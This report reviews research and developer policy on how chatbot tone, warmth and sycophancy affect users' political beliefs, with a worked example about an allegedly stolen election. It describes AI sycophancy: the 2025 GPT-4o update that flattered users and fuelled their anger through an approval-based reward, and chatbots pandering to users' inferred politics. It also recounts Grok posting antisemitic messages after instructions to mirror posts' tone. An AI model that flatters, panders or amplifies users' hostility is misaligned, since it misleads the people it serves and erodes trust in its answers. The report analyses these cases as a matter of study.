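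Their third experiment, with 1,183 people, separated validation from facts. Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots gave facts, and others only validated or disagreed. Enjoyment depended mainly on validation. People who talked to a sycophantic chatbot ended up more extreme than people who talked to a disagreeable one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Evidence also mattered more than rapport in the conspiracy experiments.

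Warmth can therefore lead to overconfidence indirectly. It makes a model more likely to agree, agreement affects which facts the model gives, and one-sided facts make people more certain. Validation also makes the conversation enjoyable enough to repeat. Separate experiments support different parts of this sequence, but nobody has tested the whole sequence, from a change in warmth to a change in political certainty.

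### Do ordinary chatbots have this effect?

The largest test of ordinary sycophancy had the opposite result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 people to make decisions such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or decided without one. The AI was GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with either ordinary instructions or instructions to be more sycophantic.

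The researchers compared the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. A negative number in the table means the AI brought the two sides closer together.

| Chatbot | Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | Change in the gap between the two sides (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic | 77% | −0.03 |

The ordinary chatbot favored the user's side but still reduced the gap between the two sides. The more sycophantic one left the gap about where it would have been without a conversation. Of 249 researchers who made predictions, 82% had expected talking to an ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

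The most likely explanation is that even a flattering chatbot gives people new information. Suppose the user in the earlier example already knew all three supporting facts and had taken them into account. A chatbot that mentions two of those facts and one opposing fact still mostly supports the user's view, but only the opposing fact is new to them. The user's odds fall from 1.5 to 0.75, so their confidence drops from 60% to 43%. People's accuracy also improved on tasks that had a correct answer, which suggests the conversations were informative.

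These results conflict less with Rathje and colleagues' than they seem to. In both projects, a chatbot with ordinary instructions did not, on average, push people towards extremes. In Rathje and colleagues' political experiments, the chatbots that hardened people's views were ones the researchers had told to validate users. Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot didn't have that effect, perhaps because nearly a quarter of its arguments still opposed the user, or because most of the decisions weren't about politics.

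The two projects also agree that a sycophantic chatbot seems to affect people's judgment more through a biased selection of reasons than through compliments. Conlon and Schwardmann rated the conversations for supporting arguments, agreement and flattery. Of the three, the share of supporting arguments best predicted a chatbot's effect on choices, and flattery was the worst predictor.

### Can a chatbot validate a feeling without endorsing a claim?

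Someone who is angry about nuclear power could receive either of these invented replies:

- "You're right to be angry. They have been paid to mislead you."
- "It makes sense to be angry if you think people are being paid to mislead you. I don't think that is true of most people who defend nuclear power."

Both replies validate the anger, but only the first accepts the accusation. The best test of whether this distinction matters to people is an experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which varied endorsement and style separately. The 804 participants imagined being in a personal dispute, such as one in which most readers of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like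 one.

Endorsement had a large effect, raising people's belief that they were in the right by 2.04 points on a 7-point scale and lowering their willingness to apologize or make amends by 1.45 points. Style had no significant effect on either measure, whether the reply endorsed the behavior or criticized it, so warm criticism was about as effective as cold criticism.

Style also had little effect on trust. People trusted endorsing replies more than critical ones, rated them more highly and were more willing to return for advice. A warm style did not significantly raise any of these ratings overall, so it did not make up for the trust lost through disagreement. It did narrow the gap between endorsing and critical replies on one measure, belief in the AI's integrity, but that result was only just significant. The legal chatbot's empathetic wording did increase trust among calm users, but its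 two versions gave the same legal advice and neither told users they had behaved badly.

People didn't recognize endorsement as flattery. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". In another of their experiments, endorsement had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. In that experiment, the researchers also labeled the same replies as coming from either an AI or a person. People rated the supposed AI as less trustworthy and its advice as worse, but it influenced their judgment just as much.

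The researchers had also considered testing neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. Chatbots that validate feelings could be misread in the same way. If the second reply about nuclear power stopped after its first sentence, an angry user might reasonably take it as agreement. To acknowledge the feeling without seeming to endorse the claim, the chatbot has to state its disagreement.

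People also experience agreement as warmth. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an agreeing chatbot with a neutral one. The team, which included the three researchers who trained the warm models, gave both chatbots identical instructions on tone, so they differed only in how they treated the user's views. People who discussed a personal problem with the agreeing chatbot rated it higher on emotional support (d = 0.54) and on recognition of their strengths (d = 0.73), but no higher on practical information (d = 0.07).

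In a later study by the same team, 500 people tried agreeing, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose the agreeing one as the one they most wanted to continue with. Those who preferred it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Ordinary chatbots already agree with users a good deal, so people may like that much agreement but dislike more.

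In a three-week trial of 1,364 people, users of the agreeing chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, but their intellectual humility did not differ from that of people who used the neutral one (d = 0.01). They were also slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7). Hruschka and Appel's listening chatbot, which disagreed with people, did raise humility. The studies differed in their topics and comparisons, but being listened to by someone who disagrees may do more to make people humble than simply being agreed with.

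All of this evidence concerns personal advice and should be applied to politics with care. People know more than a chatbot about their own quarrels but may know less about nuclear power. Cheng and colleagues also compared endorsement with criticism, so part of the large difference could come from criticism making people reconsider. A further test by the three-week trial's researchers compared agreement with neutrality in 1,099 people and found no increase in blame towards the other person after a single conversation.

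No experiment has yet varied validation and endorsement independently in a live political argument. Such a test would need four versions of a chatbot, which either acknowledge the user's anger or do not, and either dispute the user's claim or accept it. Researchers would also need to check the chatbot's factual claims in every conversation, since training or prompting it to be warm can change them.

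### How the user's tone changes the model's answers

A user's sadness made the warm models less accurate, and other cues from users can affect models that nobody has trained to be warm. In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) had a language model play users with five political outlooks, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left. These simulated users discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT and Grok without stating their ideology.

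Both chatbots changed how much they agreed with users, how much they validated them and how confident they sounded about the same facts, depending on the outlook they could infer. According to *AI Pandering*, they moved towards the user's original view in 60 to 90% of conversations, and the effect was strongest with the most extreme users. However, the simulated users had instructions to win the chatbot over, whereas real users mostly want information or help with a document. Penn State researchers also report that models mirrored a person's political views more when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation.

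Apparent evidence can also mislead a model. Iyer summarizes tests of older models on mathematics and medicine, in which the models were most likely to accept a user's mistake when the user backed it with a citation.

*How Human Is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026) studied the user's emotional tone. Participants asked GPT-4o to write a public statement for a toy company whose product had made children ill, and then asked it twice to improve the text. The researchers randomly assigned them to praise the model, express anger, blame it or stay neutral. Raters who didn't know the user's tone scored the improvement from 1 to 5.

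| User's tone | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.84 |
| Blame | 3.32 |
| Anger | 3.53 |
| Praise | 3.70 |

Praise and anger led to more improvement than a neutral tone, while the difference for blame could be due to chance. Longer prompts didn't explain the results. But the analysis covers only 131 of the 200 participants, mainly because the researchers excluded people who hadn't asked for the right kind of statement. They did this after assigning each person a tone, which can make the groups less alike. A better public statement is also different from a more accurate answer about a disputed issue.

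Participants then asked whether the company should warn its customers if a warning might destroy the business and eliminate 200 jobs. The paper is inconsistent about how anger and blame changed the model's advice. In the results section, anger was associated with less emphasis on the public interest, and blame with less emphasis on the company's. According to the abstract, anger reduced the emphasis on the company's interest and blame increased the emphasis on the public's. The overall differences between the four tones narrowly missed statistical significance, so they are weak evidence that a user's emotions change a model's moral advice.

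The tone people used with the model may also have affected how they treated other people. At the end, participants wrote an email to an imaginary employee who had forgotten a safety test. Those who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more hostile emails than those who had praised it, by roughly 0.8 standard deviations. Bernays and colleagues don't report a difference between either group and people who had stayed neutral, so praise may have made the emails kinder as much as blame made them harsher.

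## What tone do developers train assistants to use?

OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude) want their assistants to discuss contested subjects courteously, correct factual errors and withhold political opinions by default. Neither company wants an assistant to argue against a user's politics unless the user asks. Many of the experiments on polarization used chatbots that argued against users' politics without being asked, so they show what an assistant could do rather than what ChatGPT or Claude normally does.

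### How tone gets into a model

A language model first learns from a vast amount of human writing, with tones ranging from tender to abusive. Developers then narrow that range with written rules, example replies, ratings and system prompts.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the longest set of published rules, describes how the company wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI writes the rules mainly for human readers and usually aims up to three months ahead of what its models currently do. Publishing a rule therefore doesn't change a model, because staff have to turn it into training material first.

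Example replies show a model what a rule means in practice. In one of OpenAI's examples, a teenager complains about being grounded for coming home 15 minutes late. The approved reply agrees that this feels harsh, without endorsing rebellion, and asks how to make the time indoors less annoying. One rejected reply lectures the teenager about consequences, and another mocks the parents and suggests sneaking out of the window. Developers can train a model to imitate approved replies, and Ibrahim and colleagues used the same method to make their models warmer.

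Ratings work less directly. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. From many such choices, a second model, called a reward model, learns to give each reply a score r that predicts which one people will prefer. A common formula is:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A reply that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of comparisons with it. Further training then makes the assistant more likely to write high-scoring replies. If the raters like cheerful replies, the assistant becomes more cheerful, even if nobody wrote a rule about cheerfulness.

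An AI can do the rating too. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes "character training", which rewards replies that come closer to a set of written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as either conservative or liberal. Anthropic also uses a constitution, a long description of the character and values it wants Claude to have, at several stages of training. Claude uses the constitution to write some of the training data.

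In the constitution, Anthropic mostly explains its reasons instead of giving strict rules, partly because training on a narrow behavior can have wide effects. Anthropic's example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever an emotional topic comes up, which could change more than the model's advice on that topic. Similarly, models trained to be warm become less accurate as a side effect.

A system prompt is the quickest way to change tone because it doesn't require retraining. Anthropic says that its prompt can make a substantial difference to Claude's political replies but isn't foolproof. OpenAI often changes ChatGPT's style through prompts and new model versions. Its *Model Release Notes* list five such changes to its everyday models between January and May 2026. In January a new system prompt made ChatGPT more conversational, and in February an update made it "more measured and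 grounded in tone". In March OpenAI cut back on caveats and "overly declarative phrasing", then on teasers such as "You'll never believe". An experiment on ChatGPT's default tone can therefore be out of date within weeks.

Users can also choose a style for ChatGPT and adjust its warmth. OpenAI says that these controls "don't change the facts". But Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm system prompts lowered the accuracy of some models, so each setting needs testing to check that it works as intended.

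### How user approval made GPT-4o flattering

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that made it much more sycophantic. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked useful alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company concluded that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

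In an invented example of how this can happen, a user asks whether everyone who defends nuclear power is paid to do so, and the model could write either of two replies. The main score measures accuracy and usefulness, and approval is the share of users who would click thumbs-up.

| Reply | Main score | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the user politely | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Agrees enthusiastically | 0.6 | 0.9 |

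The total reward is the main score plus the approval multiplied by a weight w:

w = 0.25: correction 0.925, agreement 0.825

w = 1: correction 1.3, agreement 1.5

Once the weight on users' approval, w, passes 0.5, training favors the reply that agrees with them, even if no developer decided that the assistant should flatter people.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the sycophantic update. Results on its standard tests looked good, and users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but the company's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. A short trial of what users like is a poor safeguard against sycophancy, since participants in several experiments preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. In the Model Spec, OpenAI now commits to training for the user's benefit, which it says excludes training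 for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

The two companies' rules are similar on most points. The table draws on the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec and on Anthropic's November 2025 account of how it trains Claude.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Contested questions | give the strongest arguments for each position, with space in proportion to support and evidence | give balanced information and several perspectives, in neutral terms |
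| The assistant's own opinion | take no side by default | don't volunteer political opinions |
| Factual questions | follow the best evidence, however the user phrases the question | stay accurate and comprehensive on any topic |
| Manner | be frank and friendly, like a colleague | be respectful towards a range of views |
| Unrequested persuasion | avoid it | generally avoid it |

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. According to OpenAI, the December 2025 revision mainly added principles for teenagers, and the August 2026 revision clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. The August change matters in political arguments because people often build doubtful claims into their questions.

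OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. Most rules about tone are "guidelines", which a user can override implicitly. For example, someone who opens with "yooooooooo" should get an equally casual greeting. Rules about honesty, objectivity and sycophancy are one level higher, and only an explicit instruction can change them because, OpenAI explains, they "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". An angry message about nuclear power may therefore change the assistant's tone but shouldn't change what it reports about reactors.

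OpenAI's rules treat the two claims in the message "We should ban nuclear power. Anyone who defends it is in somebody's pay" differently. Whether to ban nuclear power is a policy question, so the assistant should set out both sides. The claim about payment is factual, and the assistant can point out that there is no evidence for it. But OpenAI doesn't want it to condemn such a theory wholesale or try to talk the user out of it. As an exception to neutrality, the assistant should clearly call fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, wrong.

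A user's request changes what the assistant may do. If a user writes "Taxes are bad. Change my mind", OpenAI expects the assistant to argue in favor of taxes and treats a polite refusal as a mistake. A user who wants to test an opinion can therefore have a conversation similar to those in the experiments.

In its rules on flattery, OpenAI separates empathy from agreement, much as the experiments on validation do. The assistant may acknowledge why someone would hold a view but should not change its answer to please them. It also may not tell white lies. For example, if a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will forgive them, the assistant shouldn't promise that she will. OpenAI also forbids pursuing an agenda through selective emphasis, which can make people overconfident.

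OpenAI also tries to keep its assistant from making pedantic corrections. If someone says that Massachusetts is their favorite state, the assistant shouldn't reply that it is technically a commonwealth. Refusals shouldn't be "preachy" either. These rules are meant to prevent a mildly condescending tone, which most of the experiments didn't test because their unfriendly chatbots were blunt, sarcastic or openly hostile.

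Some of OpenAI's advice may conflict with the techniques that improved people's feelings towards opponents. Hruschka and Appel's listening chatbot hedged and paraphrased, while OpenAI warns against excessive hedging, "therapy speak" and repeating much of what the user has said. An assistant could reconcile the two by keeping its listening responses brief and specific, but one that applied the listening prompt at every turn would probably break some of OpenAI's style rules.

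The companies differ most clearly on whether an assistant should challenge the user. OpenAI describes an assistant that is "not afraid to respectfully disagree with the user or challenge their thinking". Anthropic's character training includes the belief that "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". They may differ less in practice, because OpenAI restricts unrequested persuasion and Anthropic requires factual accuracy. Still, an assistant trained on Anthropic's trait might only correct the claim about payment, while one trained on OpenAI's wording might also ask whether the user's conclusion follows.

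Anthropic doesn't intend this restraint to excuse vagueness. Its constitution, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", which allows tact in choosing words but rules out misleading people to spare their feelings. The constitution also bars businesses from having Claude demean their users against the users' wishes. But Anthropic doesn't require companies that build on its models to follow the even-handedness standards, and OpenAI lets businesses set a one-sided point of view, so a political chatbot based on either company's model may behave differently from ChatGPT or Claude.

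Guidance on angry users has to be pieced together from several of the companies' rules. In October 2025, OpenAI added examples to the Model Spec in which the model responds to people who express distress or ungrounded beliefs by acknowledging their feelings without reinforcing inaccurate ideas. That section is about mental health, but the same approach would suit someone furious about a supposedly stolen election. Anthropic's constitution lets Claude set boundaries when a user is persistently abusive. Anger at a politician is not abuse of the assistant, and an assistant that treated it as abuse would seem to be dismissing the user's politics.

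Google has a similar default for Gemini. Its public overview of the Gemini app says the assistant should offer several perspectives on subjective topics unless the user asks for a particular one. Google also wants Gemini to avoid judging the user's point of view.

### Grok and the instruction to match a post's tone

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has given its Grok chatbot a more combative brief. In July 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, Grok's new system prompt told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. It also told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" views as long as it could substantiate them. Both instructions concern content more than tone, though a model may well adopt the manner that usually goes with such views.

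That same week, Grok began posting antisemitic messages on the social network X. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) documents the explanation that followed and quotes the three instructions given as the cause. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. The third told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its response. According to the explanation, these instructions led Grok to sometimes set aside its core values to make a reply engaging.

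Grok's failure is an extreme case of tone and content changing together. A model that matches the tone of a hateful post easily ends up expressing the same hatred. OpenAI also allows ChatGPT to adapt its tone to the user but gives objectivity priority, which is meant to prevent this. The instructions blamed for Grok's failure worked in combination, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the instruction about tone would have done alone.

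xAI publishes system prompts for Grok, which should let outsiders check what it tells the model. However, Willison found that the line about offending people was missing from the published history. Published instructions are therefore an incomplete guide to what a chatbot has actually received, and xAI's 2025 prompts can't be assumed to describe Grok today.

### How developers test for tone and bias

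OpenAI tests its models against the whole Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that cover 225 points in the document, including its rules on personality and tone. GPT-5 Thinking rates each reply five times for compliance, on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median rating is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

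The test averages fewer than three conversations per point, so it provides little evidence about any single rule. It also uses simple everyday requests rather than tricks or long arguments. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the overall percentages too seriously, because the test doesn't weight rules by importance or by how often they matter. Older models were also tested against rules that OpenAI wrote after training them.

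Automated grading is also uncertain. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three leading models judged whether replies followed such rules and agreed only moderately. They interpreted the principles and their wording differently. An instruction to have "frank, genuine friendliness" can be interpreted in many ways.

OpenAI has a separate test for politics, which comes closer to measuring tone. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and emotionally charged in either direction. A charged conservative question about the border, for instance, says that the country "is being invaded". GPT-5 Thinking scores the replies from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, on five kinds of fault:

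- user invalidation, which dismisses the user's viewpoint in political terms, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes
- user escalation, which mirrors and amplifies the political stance in the question
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

Invalidation is a matter of tone, since it goes beyond disagreement about facts. Escalation involves both tone and content, because it strengthens the user's language and framing. OpenAI found that its models rarely invalidated users or refused to answer. When they did show bias, they most often expressed opinions, covered one side more fully or escalated. On this test, at least, problems with the models' tone were more often escalation than invalidation.

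The replies showed almost no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. They were most biased on charged liberal questions. The worst-case scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, an older reasoning model. The GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Even OpenAI's own examples of objective replies scored above zero.

In a sample of real use, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure makes bias look rarer than it is in political ones. If 3.9% of replies were political, the share that Zu found among chatbot conversations, the upper limit would be:

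0.01% / 3.9% ≈ 0.26% of political replies

That is still low, but it depends on OpenAI's definition of bias and on an OpenAI grader. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* (Edwards, 2025) argues that the test is less about objectivity than OpenAI suggests. The objection has some merit, since several of the five categories concern how a model behaves towards the user and none directly scores whether its claims are true. That focus on behaviour makes the test more useful for research on tone.

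Anthropic instead gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposite sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican policy, and checks whether the replies are equally helpful. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The 2025 version used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies.

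| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The top four scores differ too little to matter. Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without them. It acknowledges that prompts can change the scores, so GPT-5's lower score may not reflect what ChatGPT users saw.

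GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs of replies they both graded, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. The two models' grades differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. The tone of a reply can apparently mislead an AI grader, as it can a person.

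A model that was equally curt with both parties could score 100% for even-handedness, so that score doesn't measure tone. Anthropic's second measure is a little closer, because it counts how often replies acknowledge the other side, including with words such as "however" and "although", which resembles conversational receptiveness. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of replies, Sonnet 4.5 in 35% and Grok 4 in 34%. But many of the requests were for persuasive essays or jokes, where a user may not want qualifications. The test also covered only single replies, mostly about American politics, so it can't show whether a model stays courteous during a long argument.

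### What independent audits have measured

Most outside audits measure slant, meaning which side an answer favors. The New York Times tested Grok's political answers before and after changes to the chatbot's instructions in 2025. The Decoder reports that by July 11 the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The audit did not measure how polite the answers were.

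Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors that measured how users perceive slant in popular models. Both Republicans and Democrats thought the models leaned left on contentious topics. The researchers could prompt many of the models to be more neutral, and more users trusted the neutral versions. Perceived slant may depend partly on tone, since a condescending answer can seem partisan even when its facts are balanced, but it's unclear from a slant rating whether people reacted to the tone or the facts.

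Princeton researchers tested people's own accounts, which is closer to ordinary use. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Center for Information Technology Policy, 2026) reports preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, collected between October 31 and November 3, 2026. A browser extension sent the same election questions through each account four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Because ChatGPT's wording varies each time it answers a question, the researchers needed the repeats to compare the effect of memory with this ordinary variation.

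Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale from −3 (most favorable to the Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to the Republicans). The models were not told which answers had drawn on memory. Answers with memory differed from answers without it by 0.12 standard deviations (about a tenth of a point) more than two answers without memory differed from each other. Memory also moved answers towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers.

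The researchers found no substantial difference in tone between personalized and ordinary answers. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, which a user would find hard to notice. This suggests that memory didn't change ChatGPT's tone much, but it doesn't establish what that tone was. In *AI Pandering*, the amount of validation varied with the user's apparent politics, but those simulated users were trying to win the chatbots over. The Princeton participants' accounts sent a fixed list of questions, which gave ChatGPT little emotion to respond to.

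An audit of tone would need to send angry and calm versions of the same political message through real accounts, continue each conversation for several turns, and score courtesy separately from slant. OpenAI's charged questions cover part of this, but they test only single replies, which the company grades itself.

### US federal rules on neutrality

An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the models that the American government buys to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, issued guidance on putting these principles into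 contracts.

The order applies to federal purchases, not to chatbots the public uses, though a company that sells the same model to the government and the public may prefer to train it only once. The order's requirements concern truth and political neutrality and don't mention warmth or courtesy, so a model could meet them while being brusque with everyone.

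## What tone should assistants be trained to use?

Respectful disagreement is the tone with the most evidence behind it. Hruschka and Appel's listening chatbot improved people's feelings towards opponents and was no less persuasive than a blunt one. Whether developers should make this tone the default also depends on questions that no experiment can answer, such as whether people ought to feel warmer towards their opponents.

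### Four candidates

A detached assistant would answer everyone in the same plain tone, without sympathy or reproach. The best argument for it is that it treats users alike and doesn't try to manage their feelings. There is also evidence that opposed groups can accept the same even-handed answer. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate AI replies to questions on 20 divisive issues, including abortion and gun control. The two sides' average approval of a reply is written as s₁ and s₂, each from 0 to 1. Their method discards a reply if another has higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other. Of the replies that remain, it counts the one with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|, as the most neutral. The table gives averages over all the issues.

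| Reply | Conservative side | Liberal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 with a paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 without special instructions | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.1 without special instructions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

Grok's reply and the two-sided reply have equally small gaps, but both sides preferred the two-sided reply, so it is the better choice. On average, people rated it less than 10% lower than a reply that took their own side, though the difference reached 26% among conservatives on abortion.

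These ratings concern balance more than tone. Participants did praise the tone as respectful and neutral more often in the two-sided replies than in the models' ordinary ones. But some people who disliked a reply found its cost-benefit analysis of a moral problem dehumanizing, and a detached tone risks the same reaction. Replies to emotionally or politically charged questions also got lower approval, and angry users tend to ask such questions. Detachment isn't free of values either. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that the idea of neutrality already favors tolerance and civility over other ways of doing politics.

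An assistant that disagrees respectfully says openly where it disagrees, acknowledges what the user has right, and asks about the rest. The strongest argument for this tone is that it treats the user as someone who can weigh and answer an objection. Hruschka and Appel conclude that safeguards on language models should cover how a model converses as well as what content it may produce.

A warm assistant would share the user's indignation or worry before turning to the facts. People often write partly to say that something matters to them, and a reply that skips this may miss much of their point. In Li and Shih's experiment on workplace anger, validation calmed people a little. The main worry is the loss of accuracy that Ibrahim and colleagues found in models trained to be warm. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) attributes much of the decline after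 one kind of fine-tuning to the change in training material, not to the warm rewriting. But Ibrahim and colleagues' cold models were also trained on rewritten conversations and lost little or no accuracy, so the two projects don't fully agree. In the 2026 paper, training that rewarded empathy directly still weakened factual recall. How much warmth reduces accuracy seems to vary with the model, the task and the training method.

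Users could also choose the tone themselves. Some people want sympathy and others find it cloying, and they know their own preference better than a developer does. Fisher and colleagues discuss a stronger version, "reflective neutrality", in which each user gets a system whose political bias matches their own. They rate it well for usefulness, clarity and user control but poorly for safety and fairness. Letting users choose only the tone avoids much of that problem, provided the facts stay the same. An assistant might instead guess the right tone from a user's apparent politics, but then the user would lose that choice. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) points out that neither of the developer documents it examines explains how to treat a user whose politics the model has inferred.

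### One angry message, four replies

Suppose a user writes, "They mailed ballots to dead people and stole the election. Why is nobody in jail?" In this invented example, the county election office did mail 212 ballots to people who had died, after ignoring two warnings to update its list. Staff rejected the three that came back, and the winner led by 4,100 votes. The user is right that dead people were mailed ballots, but the election wasn't stolen. The replies below all give these facts.

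- Detached: "The county mailed 212 ballots to people who had died, after ignoring two warnings to update its list. Three came back, and staff rejected all three. The winner led by 4,100 votes. Those ballots did not decide the election."
- Respectful disagreement: "You're right that the county mailed ballots to people who had died. It sent 212, after ignoring two warnings to update its list. I see the result differently, though. Three came back, staff rejected all three, and the winner led by 4,100 votes, so those ballots did not decide it. What would the county have to do for you to trust the next count?"
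- Warm: "That is infuriating, and I can see why you're upset. You deserve an election office that does its job, and this one mailed 212 ballots to people who had died, after ignoring two warnings to update its list. I hope it's some comfort that only three came back, staff rejected all three, and the winner led by 4,100 votes. Those ballots did not decide the election."
- Chosen by a user who likes bluntness: "You've got this half wrong. The county did mail 212 ballots to people who had died, after ignoring two warnings to update its list. But three came back, staff rejected all three, and the winner led by 4,100 votes. Those ballots did not decide the election."

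The warm reply follows the instructions in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the preprint of a study by Ibrahim and colleagues. The researchers told a model to express empathy for the user's particular situation and to offer gentle comfort when the information was difficult. Even with the facts fixed, the tone adds some content, such as the judgment that the user deserves better. The respectful and warm replies are also about 25 words longer than the detached one.

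The table shows what the experiments predict.

| Reply | Belief that the election was stolen | Feelings about the other side | Trust in the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detached | falls about as much as with a friendlier reply | no experiment applies | in one small experiment, angry users trusted plain wording more than empathetic wording |
| Respectful disagreement | falls about as much as with a blunt reply | warmer, at least straight afterwards | not measured, but users are much more willing to talk again |
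| Warm | falls about as much, if the facts survive | no experiment applies | mixed: validation improved ratings of one chatbot, but empathetic wording cost another the trust of angry users |
| Chosen by the user | no experiment applies | no experiment applies | no experiment applies |

The predictions about belief come mainly from experiments on conspiracy theories. Those experiments used much longer conversations, so a reply of 40 to 70 words would change beliefs less. The claim is also half true, and none of the experiments examined half-true claims separately. Partly true beliefs may be harder to change, since Costello and colleagues' chatbot was more effective against theories rated false or mostly false.

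It is unclear whether assistants should be trained to reply bluntly. Hruschka and Appel's blunt chatbot left people colder towards opponents, but nobody in that experiment had asked for bluntness. Someone who has asked for it may take "half wrong" as plain speaking. Letting users choose a tone from a menu carries the opposite risk, that they will choose flattery.

### Can a calm reply treat justified anger as a fault?

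In a 1965 debate at the Cambridge Union, the writer James Baldwin spoke about what the United States had done to its Black citizens. William F. Buckley, a conservative editor, agreed that the situation was dreadful but warned that anger would only hurt Black Americans' cause. In *The Aptness of Anger*, the philosopher Srinivasan (2018) calls this the counterproductivity critique and objects that whether anger helps is the wrong question. Anger can be apt, meaning that it fits what happened, even when it makes things worse.

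On this account, anger is apt only if there is a real moral wrong and the angry person knows of it, is angry because of it and is angry in proportion to it. In the ballot example, anger at an office that ignored two warnings could meet all these conditions. Anger at a stolen election can't, because nobody stole it. If the user had good reason to believe the election was stolen, Srinivasan would call that anger "excused but inapt". A single message can therefore contain both apt and inapt anger, and "calm down" is a bad answer to either because it overlooks the real wrong and doesn't correct the user's false belief about the other.

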